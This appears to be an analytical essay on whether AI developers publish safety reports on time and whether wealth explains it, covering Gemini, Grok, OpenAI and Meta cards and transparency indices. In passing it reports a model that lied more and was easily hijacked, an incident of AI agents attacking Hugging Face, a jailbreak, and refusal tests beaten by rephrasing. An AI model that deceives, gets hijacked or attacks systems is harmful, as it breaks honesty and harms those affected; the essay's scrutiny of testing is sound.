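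Google also changed its promises about shorter reports. In April it said it would publish reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences", with one coming soon, and it published that one twelve days later. By 9 May it had removed that statement and said instead that it might update its model cards "from time-to-time".

### "Pre-release testing"

Google also said in its defense that it had tested the model, even though it hadn't published the results. A spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that Google had carried out "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before the release. Development evaluations track a model during training. Staff outside the development team run assurance evaluations, which check the model's behavior against Google's content policies, among other things. The spokesperson did not mention dangerous-capability evaluations.

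In the April card, Google listed evaluations under its safety framework among its tests and wrote that it had run "a range of evaluations" prior to release. In the May card, it dropped the words "prior to release" and added that its tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach the critical levels. Google may have reworded the passage only because the card now covered two versions. Or it may have released the model based on the older tests and finished the new ones afterwards.

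Google had agreed in the White House commitments to publish its evaluations, so completing every test by 25 March would not be enough to answer the complaint. Its spokesperson said only that a report was "forthcoming". If the tests were complete, cost is less likely to have been the obstacle, because Google had already paid for the testing, which is the expensive part.

### The lawmakers' letter

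On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, of breaking the Seoul commitments. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns for digital rights. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Nolan and TIME both date the Seoul summit to February 2024, but it took place in May of that year.

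The lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for safety reports on all future releases, and to say which government agencies and other outside parties tested each model, and when. They also rejected the "experimental" label as an excuse. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared using the label to a carmaker asking the public for feedback when the brakes fail.

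PauseAI's background paper, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, argues that Google violated the spirit of paragraph I by publishing its first report weeks after launch without mentioning outside testers. The argument is weak on timing, because paragraph I requires companies to assess risks before deployment but sets no date for publishing the assessment. Under the same paragraph, companies are expected to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

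PauseAI has a stronger case under paragraph VIII, in which companies promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. In April, Nolan and Kahn asked Google whether the British or American government institutes had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google did not answer. Because the paragraph says "if at all", even one sentence saying that the institutes had not tested the model would have been acceptable, and it would have cost Google nothing. Google could still argue that the paragraph concerns its general procedures and doesn't require it to account for every model.

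Google answered in August through a spokesperson, who said that the company was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI [Britain's AI Security Institute] and other third-party testers". Google named three of the other testers to TIME: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it acknowledged that the British institute had received the model only after the March release, too late to warn Google about any problems before the launch.

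Croft asked how much of Google's "huge investment in AI" went to public safety and how much to computing power. That is a good question about testing, but Google would not have needed a larger safety budget to name the testers or publish finished results on time.

Another objection is that the lawmakers singled out one of the less secretive companies. PauseAI's British director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group chose Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London, and that it was concerned about other companies too. TIME added that xAI had yet to publish a safety report for Grok 4. That statement was already out of date if the 20 August date on xAI's card is correct.

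### The later Gemini models

Google was more patient with its new Deep Think mode. In the blog post *Gemini 2.5*, it said it was "taking extra time" to run more safety evaluations and consult experts. So the company was sometimes willing to delay a product for safety, even one it considered the best in the field.

The next table shows the main cards since then, with dates from Google's list as of November 2026. The right-hand column shows whether Google's frontier safety page, as of July 2026, also offered a separate report with the full results.

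| Model | Date of card | Separate safety report listed in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | no |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | no |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | no |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | card dated later |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | card dated later |

Google dates each model card by its latest update, so it published the first version on or before that date. The Gemini 3 Pro card is dated 18 November 2025, the day Google launched the model, so the card was out by the end of launch day. The Gemini 3.8 Flash card is dated 2 September 2026, which the technology site iClarified reported as that model's launch date. For at least these two models, Google cut the reporting lag from 22 days to none.

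Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and restricted access at first, according to 9to5Google. It is unclear whether Google first published the model card on 13 October or only revised it that day. If the card was new, early users had the model for 13 days without one. Otherwise, there may have been no delay.

Google's reports became more detailed with Gemini 3 Pro. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind said it was including more information than in earlier cards, such as the training data, distribution and intended uses. None of these is a safety test, but Google also published a separate report on severe risks. There, Google DeepMind explains how it used published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own judgment to choose the scenarios in which the model might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. It also admits that its estimates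 of the resulting harm are highly uncertain because there is little history to base them on. The Gemini 2.5 Pro card contains no such account for these weapons.

Google does not seem to have kept this up. Google DeepMind states on its frontier safety page that its safety reports contain the full results of its evaluations and its model cards contain a summary. In July 2026, the only safety report on that page was for Gemini 3 Pro. If the page was complete, Google had published only summaries of its evaluations for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Yet Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes that model as the company's most advanced for complex tasks.

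The once-per-family policy would explain the gap, since Google describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as part of the Gemini 3 series. It may count the Flash models as part of that series too. Parts of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card, including the section on acceptable use, refer readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card, which probably does no harm where nothing has changed. But if Google counts every model from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash as one family, its policy required only one full report for more than nine months of releases.

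## How common is the practice, and do richer developers report more?

If cost kept developers from publishing safety reports, the richest ones should publish the most. Google and xAI alone are not enough to test this, because critics singled out Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 as bad examples. Other disputed releases, from OpenAI and Meta, widen the sample a little, and counts that include companies nobody complained about widen it more.

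### Disputed releases at OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, in early February 2025. It published the system card about three weeks later, a delay close to Google's 22 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Access was narrower, since OpenAI began with subscribers to its most expensive plan. Transformer mentioned the case in the newsletter that criticized Google, and added that OpenAI had described some of its safety testing when asked. Google had not answered before the newsletter went out. OpenAI's answer to one journalist does not replace a report, but it suggests that the company had run at least some tests and was slow to write them up.

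In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability available at the time. This is a better argument than Google's "experimental" label. The July 2023 White House text that OpenAI signed covers only models more powerful than the industry's best, and OpenAI released a stronger model, o3, with a card that same month. But the argument assumes that a less capable model is also safer, and the Grok cards show that this can be wrong. Outsiders know only from xAI's card for Grok Code Fast 1 that the model, which knew much less virology than Grok 4, lied more often and was far easier for attackers to hijack.

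Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with a model card that contained little about safety. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored what companies disclose about their main models. Llama 4 met one of the five indicators on risks and none of the five on safeguards, though Mamirov and colleagues did find material on critical risks and safeguards in its documentation. Meta was more open about other things, estimating the greenhouse gas emissions from training at 1,999 tons, and it was the only American tech giant in the index to disclose any environmental figure. The lack of detail about safety matters more than it would for a chatbot that runs on a company's own servers, because anyone can download Llama 4, and Meta cannot recall the model or add a filter to every copy.

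Meta may be publishing safety reports for its newer Muse models. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns safety reports into trading cards, includes Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Glimmer from August 2026 and Muse Spark 1.3 from September. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), who received their evidence in June, had already credited Meta with running more internal and external tests than before, but faulted it for omitting tests of manipulation and not disclosing its risk thresholds. They also noticed a change in Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI after it reshuffled its leadership. Meta was already one of the world's largest companies when it released Llama 4, so the change in leadership is a likelier explanation for the improvement than additional money.

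### What the company rankings measure

The large AI developers scored highest in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments. OpenAI met 83.3% of the 30 indicators, Anthropic 80.0%, Google 76.7% and Microsoft 73.3%, while Amazon and Meta each met 66.7%. The sixteen signatories averaged 53%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before evidence collection ended.

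Seven of the indicators concern public reporting. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since companies benefit from advertising a capable model. They have less incentive to report weaknesses. OpenAI had the highest total but got no credit for reporting its model's limitations or suitable uses.

These scores were a poor guide to what the companies did next. Wang and colleagues collected evidence only up to 31 December 2024. Less than three months later Google, which had the third-highest score, released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report. The indicators also don't measure timing, so a company could publish every card six weeks late and still get full marks for reporting. Companies whose models produce neither sound nor pictures automatically got the points for watermarking.

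Wan and colleagues, a team from Stanford and other universities, used a harder test, scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators that range from the sources of training data to protection for whistleblowers. Two team members independently graded each company and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 grades. The team then sent each company its scores and let it correct them or disclose more. The average final score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

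The average had been 58 in 2024. Some companies became much more secretive over the next year, while others lost points partly because the questions had changed. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators for the 2025 edition, kept only nine unchanged, and made several of the old ones stricter.

Most of the hundred indicators have little to do with safety reports. For example, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labor and electricity. The five on risks are much more relevant. One covers whether the developer evaluated the model's risks before release and disclosed the results when it released the model. Others cover whether it listed the risks it considered, named its outside testers, and published enough code for others to repeat its tests. IBM met all five. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Israeli company AI21 Labs met three, while Amazon and the business software company Writer met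 two. Google, Meta and DeepSeek met one each, and xAI, Alibaba, Mistral and Midjourney met none.

xAI's result needs a qualification. Wan and colleagues scored each company's main model as of May 2025, which for xAI was Grok 3, so the Grok 4 card came too late to help. In Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, which gives the reasons for each grade, the team often had little more than the Grok 3 press release to go on. xAI earned one point on the first 26 indicators, for disclosing that it owned the computers on which it trained the model.

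Mamirov and colleagues gave xAI about 80%, in the same range as Anthropic and Microsoft. Part of the gap between 80 and 14 comes from the date, since their review of leading models included Grok 4.1, for which xAI did publish a card. The rest comes from the method, which put 45% of the weight on safety evaluations and critical risks, subjects that xAI's cards cover, and very little on electricity or labor. They also had three language models judge, by majority vote, whether public documents dealt with each subject. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3. The method can show whether a card has a section on hacking, but it is much less reliable for judging whether the tests behind that section were any good. None of the categories covers whether the report came out before the public had the model.

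The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, relies on expert judgment instead. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence on nine companies, covering 37 indicators and gathered up to 3 June 2026. They gave each company letter grades in six areas, which the institute converted to numbers, with an A worth 4.0, and averaged. Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.88 and 0.87. xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and the French company Mistral (0.33) failed. The institute's table gives OpenAI a C, but one line of its text says C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reports a C, which fits the score.

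One of the six areas, risk assessment, covers the tests that companies ran on their current main models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta got a D+ and xAI got a D-. The other four companies failed. One reviewer complained of "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, such as the lack of data on whether its models could do AI research.

The overall grades are less useful here because they cover so much else. The experts also considered military contracts, lawsuits over suicides and the treatment of whistleblowers, and each could weigh the evidence as they liked. A company's grade could depend on whether it had completed the institute's own survey, or had endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A developer could disagree with that call and still publish excellent safety reports.

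xAI scored 1.23 and Meta 1.06 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that July. A year later, Meta had risen to 1.32 and xAI had fallen to 0.65, although xAI had published several cards in between. xAI may have fallen because the index covers more than safety reports. By the 2026 edition, the institute had added indicators on serious incidents and military use, and xAI failed the area that contains them, partly because people had reportedly used Grok to make sexualized pictures of minors. xAI also left the institute's survey unanswered for the first time. The fall therefore doesn't show that xAI's reports got worse. The reviewers also could not have considered the cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, which came out after they had received their evidence.

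### Counting releases

A ranking gives each company one score, so it can't show how often a company releases a model with no safety report. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted releases instead, reviewing 857 models that nine Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It looked for safety-test results tied to a named model and did not count general claims that a developer had tested a model or trained it to be safe. The Indian Express reported the results in October 2026.

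SemiAnalysis found such results for 31 of the 857 releases, or 3.6%. Developers published them by launch day for nine releases, or 1.1% of the total, and after launch for the other 22. The firm found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably came with general statements about safety.

SemiAnalysis's 3.6% figure for Chinese developers is easy to misuse. It covers every release since 2021, two years before the White House commitments, and presumably includes many small variants of larger models. A developer that tested its best model thoroughly and then released twenty cut-down versions of it would score poorly. Releases such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Pro would also lower the scores of American developers. SemiAnalysis published no matching figure for them, so the count doesn't show how much worse the Chinese developers are.

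Some of the 813 may also have had results that the firm missed. Safety information is often scattered over cards, blog posts and technical papers. When Wan and colleagues had an AI program repeat their searches on six companies, it found relevant information that the human team had missed on 8 to 17 indicators per company, though people had to remove its mistakes. A developer may also have run tests and kept the results private, as SemiAnalysis acknowledges.

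The firm also found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published dangerous-capability tests that covered hacking, biology and loss of control. This finding doesn't depend on how many small models the firm counted. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could afford such tests. Their government's rules may explain the difference. According to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules mainly govern AI applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to publish risk assessments based on what a model can do.

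Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of January 2026, which came from many countries. They searched the models' cards for words related to safety. Of the 500 models, 498 had a card and 376 had a section or field on safety. The number of safety terms depended mostly on who had made the model. Meta's and Google's cards contained many and the cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few, though all three companies could afford to write more.

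The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many such terms a model's card contained. If developers wrote fuller cards because more people relied on their models, the cards for popular models should have contained more safety terms. However, Chae and colleagues counted words, so a card that warns that a model "may generate harmful content" scores a point even if the developer never tested for it. They also complain that many safety sections consist of such warnings.

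### Page counts

Counting pages has the same weakness. A post from July 2026 gave 319 pages for Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, 77 for OpenAI's on GPT-5.6 and 26 for Google's on Gemini 3. These figures are too rough to rank the developers by openness, and the one for Gemini may cover only one of Google's two documents on Gemini 3 Pro. Free Systems counts words instead, which at least removes differences in layout, and gives 28,000 for GPT-6 Astra.

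A model card's length can reveal little about the safety tests it covers. The two best-known cases are Google's April 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's card for Grok 4. Both are seven pages long, but only xAI's contains results from dangerous-capability tests. The Grok 4.5 card is about three times as long but omits the hijacking test on which Grok 4.20 had done badly.

Extra pages are useful if they describe how a developer ran a test and what result would have worried it. They can also make a bad result hard to find. About three lines are enough to give a biosecurity expert a model's virology score, the experts' score for comparison, and whether the safeguards were on.

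### Resources beside disclosure

The next table lists an indicator of each company's resources, three measures of disclosure, and its usual reporting lag. No single financial measure covers all seven companies, so the second column gives whatever figure indicates what each could spend. The rents come from Forkast's report on SpaceXAI, OpenAI's expected revenue from Transformer, and the cost of IBM's model from Wan and colleagues. The usual lags for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also come from Transformer, which criticized Google in March 2025 for releasing a model without a card when those three published cards with theirs.

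| Company | Sign of resources | White House indicators met (2024) | Stanford risk indicators met, of 5 (2025) | Future of Life Institute score (2026) | Usual reporting lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | rents computing from SpaceXAI for $920 million a month | 76.7% | 1 | 2.01 | 22 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro; none for at least two later models |
| Meta | among the largest companies by market value | 66.7% | 1 | 1.32 | usually none; not established for Muse |
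| Amazon | among the largest companies by market value | 66.7% | 2 | not graded | not established |
| OpenAI | expected revenue of $12.7 billion in 2025 | 83.3% | 3 | 2.28 | usually none; about three weeks for Deep Research |
| Anthropic | rents computing from SpaceXAI for about $1.25 billion a month | 80.0% | 3 | 2.66 | usually none |
| xAI | receives both of the rents above | not a signatory | 0 (Grok 3) | 0.65 | 42 days for Grok 4; none for Grok 4.6 |
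| IBM | spent about $10 million on one of its Granite models | 53.3% | 5 | not graded | not established |

Wealth does not predict reporting in this group. Google and Meta are much larger businesses than OpenAI and Anthropic but score lower on all three measures. xAI scores lowest on every measure that includes it, though its parent company now collects more than $2 billion a month from two of its rivals. IBM is also large, but it did best on the Stanford risk indicators, with a family of models that cost very little compared with the others'.

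Some evidence suggests that richer developers do disclose more. In the White House study, the six highest scores went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten signatories, and all six spend heavily on AI. But the other ten include Apple and Nvidia, which are also rich. Several of the ten also do little model-building of their own, so parts of the commitments apply poorly to them. Membership may matter more than money, since the forum publishes guidance to help its members meet such commitments.

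The Stanford results suggest that richer developers disclose less about one subject, their computing. Wan and colleagues found that the developers of the models thought to have used the most computing power revealed the least about it. Companies may keep quiet because they see their computing as a competitive advantage. This doesn't directly bear on safety tests, but it shows that heavy spending can give a company more information it wants to withhold.

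Only five companies have both a Future of Life Institute score and some estimate of their lag in the table, which is too few to settle the question either way. The order of their scores is far from the order of their wealth, and even a nearly perfect match would be only modest evidence. Five companies can be ranked in 120 orders, and five of those match the wealth order exactly or with one neighboring pair swapped. If wealth had nothing to do with reporting, a match that close would still occur one time in 24.

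All five companies are also rich, so the table can show that extra billions don't make a company report more, but not how a developer with very little money would behave. Money may still matter, just as height matters in basketball even though it hardly predicts who scores most in a professional league, where almost everyone is tall.

Comparing a company with itself over time gives better evidence. Google eliminated its reporting lag within eight months, at least for Gemini 3 Pro, but it could have afforded to publish a model card promptly in March 2025 just as easily. xAI's lag also shrank. Its circumstances changed more, because SpaceX bought it, but xAI could already afford to produce a seven-page document when it was training Grok 4.

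OpenAI's rank in the Stanford index fell while the company was growing quickly. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, OpenAI fell from second in 2023 to fifth in 2025, and Meta fell from first to last. OpenAI reportedly expected its revenue to triple in 2025 alone, so a lack of money can't explain its drop. The questions changed between editions, but they were the same for all six companies, so the change in order is harder to dismiss than the fall in the average score.

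Wan and colleagues conclude that the differences mainly reflect how much each company prioritizes transparency. Their three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, so customer demands may explain part of the difference.

Staff time may matter too. Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to answer all 100 questions about themselves, usually within four weeks, and one that declined said its team was too busy. Companies that answered tended to score higher. But Google, Meta and OpenAI all had staff prepare answers, and Google and Meta still met only one of the five indicators on risks.

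## When a safety report is missing, was the testing missing too?

A developer that publishes no safety report may have tested its model thoroughly and kept the results private. It may also have run a few hurried tests, finished testing after the launch, or not tested at all. Without a report, outsiders can't tell which of these happened.

The likely reason for a missing safety report depends on how much testing the company did. A company that already has test results has paid for them, so cost can't be what keeps it from publishing. It may worry about how readers will react, or nobody may have found time to write the results up. If a company tested in a hurry, the launch date was probably the obstacle, and a bigger budget would not have moved it. Only a company that skipped the tests saved their full cost, and even that company may have skipped them out of indifference rather than to save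 money.

### The argument over Grok 4

In the days after xAI launched Grok 4, safety researchers argued publicly about whether the company had tested it. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that Google and OpenAI, for all their faults, "at least do something, anything to assess safety pre-deployment and document findings", and that xAI did not. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, called it "false" that the company had run no dangerous-capability evaluations. Al-Sibai reported both posts in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*. Hendrycks gave no results, and xAI did not reply when Nolan asked whether a system card existed.

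Marks had no obvious way to know what testing xAI had done in private. In another post he wondered "what evals they ran" and whether xAI had run them properly, which assumes that it ran some. He and Hendrycks may have disagreed more about whether unpublished tests deserve any credit than about whether xAI tested the model.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work at OpenAI, was more careful. He complained that xAI had released no information about safety tests, and said it was "unclear if any safety training was done", meaning training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. He also objected to behavior that any user could see, writing that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods and that its "companion mode" seemed to encourage emotional dependence. An anonymous user of the forum LessWrong tested the model informally and reported that it had no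 meaningful safeguards.

Barak acknowledged that he works for a competitor, as Marks does, but said his criticism was "not about competition". Hendrycks also had an interest, as an adviser to xAI, but he was much better placed to know the facts. xAI's Grok 4 card lists him as a co-author of the papers behind the virology test, MASK and AgentHarm, so he had helped create several of the tests the company later reported. That makes his claim believable, but it doesn't show that xAI ran those tests before the launch.

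### What the August card settles

The card shows that xAI had run dangerous-capability tests by 20 August 2025, but it gives no dates for them. xAI says it is reporting on the versions "now available to our customers", meaning the August versions. Hendrycks had made his claim by 17 July, when Nolan's article appeared. Even if he was right, xAI could have run the tests in the eight days after the launch.

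xAI also removed the detail that would have been most useful for settling the question. According to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the first version of the card named the UK AI Security Institute as the outside tester. xAI deleted the name on 21 or 22 August without announcing the change or altering the "last updated" date. It also deleted a paragraph, which AI Lab Watch preserved, about what the institute had found. Without its safeguards, Grok 4 posed "a plausible risk" of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, much like other leading models on the market.

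There may be an innocent explanation, for example that the institute had not approved the wording. But xAI kept the reassuring part of the findings, that Grok 4 was a weaker hacker than a human professional, and dropped the worrying part. Readers of the current card also don't know whom to ask for the dates of the outside tests.

After Grok 4's model card came out, AI Lab Watch asked the model directly for instructions to make a nerve agent. Grok 4 still answered, though xAI had reported that it answered at most 1% of harmful requests. About a week later, it refused. AI Lab Watch suspected that xAI's test requests were unrealistic, perhaps because they stated the harmful purpose outright. The card supports this, since xAI describes the requests as "demonstrating clear intent" to commit crimes. A model could refuse all such requests and still answer the same question from someone who gave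 no reason for asking.

On this evidence, xAI probably ran some standard tests around the time of the launch, withheld the results for about six weeks, and did some of its work on safeguards later. If so, the price of those tests does not explain the delay in publishing. We know less about whether xAI skipped more demanding tests. Google's claim that it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release was more specific than Hendrycks's claim, but outsiders had to take both on trust.

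### From months to days at OpenAI

Sometimes people inside a company say that it tested too little. According to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 and only days for o3. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester saying that "this is when we should be more cautious, not less". All three articles repeat the Financial Times's account, which relied largely on unnamed people, so they don't confirm each other.

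Developers can sometimes do the same amount of testing in less time, since a computer can ask a model hundreds of multiple-choice questions in an afternoon. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

That reply is weaker for tests that are hard to automate. OpenAI had committed to checking how dangerous a model could become if someone customized it for misuse. For this, testers have to assemble specialized data, for instance on biology, train a copy of the model on it (called fine-tuning), and bring in outside experts to judge the results. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, OpenAI mentioned a fine-tuned GPT-4o that could solve one biological task, but gave no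 such result for newer models. OpenAI answered that there is no standard requirement for fine-tuning and that it documents its methods openly. Even if OpenAI broke no industry rule, it may have fallen short of its own commitment.

OpenAI also tested "checkpoints", versions of a model saved before development was finished. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. OpenAI may well be right, since Google's March and May versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar hacking skills. But outsiders can't check this unless the company repeats at least a few tests on the final version and publishes both sets of scores.

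Some of the people involved complained of too few resources as well as too little time. City AM put OpenAI's value at $300 billion, so if testers lacked staff or computing power, the company had chosen to use those resources elsewhere. The Decoder reports that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the AI companies are "all in a rush".

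Even employees may not know how much testing their company has done. One former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete that few people there shared details about safety procedures. The employee also said they were never sure which promises the company had kept or who was responsible for them. If this uncertainty was common, a leak from one employee is weak evidence about whether testing was done.

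OpenAI seems to have been more cautious with its recent releases. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that in June 2026 OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, because the US government had asked it to allow time for safety evaluations before a public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of development and use, that these requirements slow the company's releases, and that it has held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. This is OpenAI's own account, but a company that withholds its newest model gives up sales, which makes the account more credible. OpenAI tightened its rules after an incident in July in which its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, but it could already have afforded more than a few days of testing in 2025.

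### Published results that don't support the conclusion

A published report doesn't guarantee good testing either. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* examined reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic from the first half of 2025. It found that the companies usually did not explain why their results, which often looked strong, showed that a model was safe.

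OpenAI concluded from its biology tests, for example, that o3 was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but had not reached that point. It supported this with four tests of knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of them, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI said the test was close to its ceiling. A reader who saw only these scores might well have concluded that o3 could already help novices. OpenAI did not say what score would have changed its mind, or why a model that knew as much as an expert couldn't help a novice.

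OpenAI may still have been right, since such tests measure knowledge rather than practical skill. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes many questions in WMDP, a common test of weapons-related knowledge, as closer to a science quiz than to real laboratory work. It also found that models soon get nearly perfect scores on most public multiple-choice biology tests. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model is dangerous, and no evidence that it is safe, because only a low score could have shown that the model lacked the knowledge.

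Scores also depend on how hard the tester tries to get the best out of a model. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it to allow several attempts at each task and got about 0.72. A model with a 15% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in eight, if the attempts are independent. Allowing several attempts is the fairer measure for programming, where a user can run the code and keep whatever works, but it is less fair for a biology question, where a novice can't easily recognize the right answer.

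Poor testing can almost completely hide a model's skill. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with a better setup, the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%. AI Lab Watch accepts that the model was not dangerous, but Meta reached that conclusion from tests that could not support it.

Readers can catch such faults only if the company describes its tests, and the descriptions often lack detail. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the reporting checklist by McCaslin and colleagues to three safety reports and gave credit for every item that a report met at least partly.

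| Safety report | Best-described test: checklist items met, of those that applied |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | at least 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Yet 16 of the 23 checklist items were at least partly met by one or more of the three reports. Each company could have improved its report a good deal by copying what its rivals already did.

Researchers were still raising the same doubts in 2026. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, said that test results are little help in predicting how a model behaves in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that researchers had not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems well, and that results become less accurate as systems grow more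 complex.

Anthropic made a related point in a research paper that November, which Kumari covered in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The paper warned that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not show how a model behaves in real use. For example, a user can rephrase a request over a long conversation until the model complies. Many safety reports, including some of Anthropic's own, feature refusal rates prominently.

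A long safety report can still miss flaws in a model's safeguards. Anthropic published one for Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government barred foreigners from using the model. The government reportedly acted because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let the model search for weaknesses in software, according to the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models did. No company can try every possible prompt, so the episode doesn't prove that Anthropic tested carelessly.

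### How an outsider could tell

A developer could answer most questions about timing by publishing a log that lists, for each test, the model version, the date the test ended, and whether the safeguards were on. If xAI had published such a log with its August card, readers could have seen whether the virology test came before 9 July. Readers could also use a log to see whether a company had tested only an early checkpoint, or had never tested for hacking.

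Most developers probably have these dates already. xAI ran its hacking exercises with Inspect, a testing program developed by the UK AI Security Institute, and such software normally records when each run happened. Adding the dates to the card would have taken xAI almost no effort.

A company could still leave out tests that went badly or give a date that nobody can verify. Naming outside testers helps, because a journalist can ask them what they tested and when. The answer can matter, as when Google admitted how late the British institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro.

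Readers need to know more about evaluators than their names. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and how much access they had to the model. Access matters because the safeguards on a public version can block answers the model could otherwise give.

The nonprofit METR, which tests advanced models, publishes a dated list of its assessments in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* and marks those it did in partnership with the developer. It sometimes tests models after release without the developer's involvement. METR takes no payment for this work, but it accepts access and free use of models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. An evaluator that depends on a company for access has some reason not to offend it, and NPR describes the relationship as lopsided.

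In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for closer outside checks. Apollo will place a team of six inside the company for four months and publish two reports, which will list any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. The blogger Zvi welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but argued that they fall short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. The list of unanswered questions is still valuable, because ordinary safety reports rarely list what testers could not check.

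Confidentiality will still limit what the public can verify. That same month, METR published a review of how fast Anthropic was developing AI, based on the company's internal data. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their development. A developer would find it harder to justify withholding the dates of its safety tests this way, because knowing that a virology test ended on 2 July would not help a competitor build a better model.

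## What do a safety report and standard tests cost, in money and in days?

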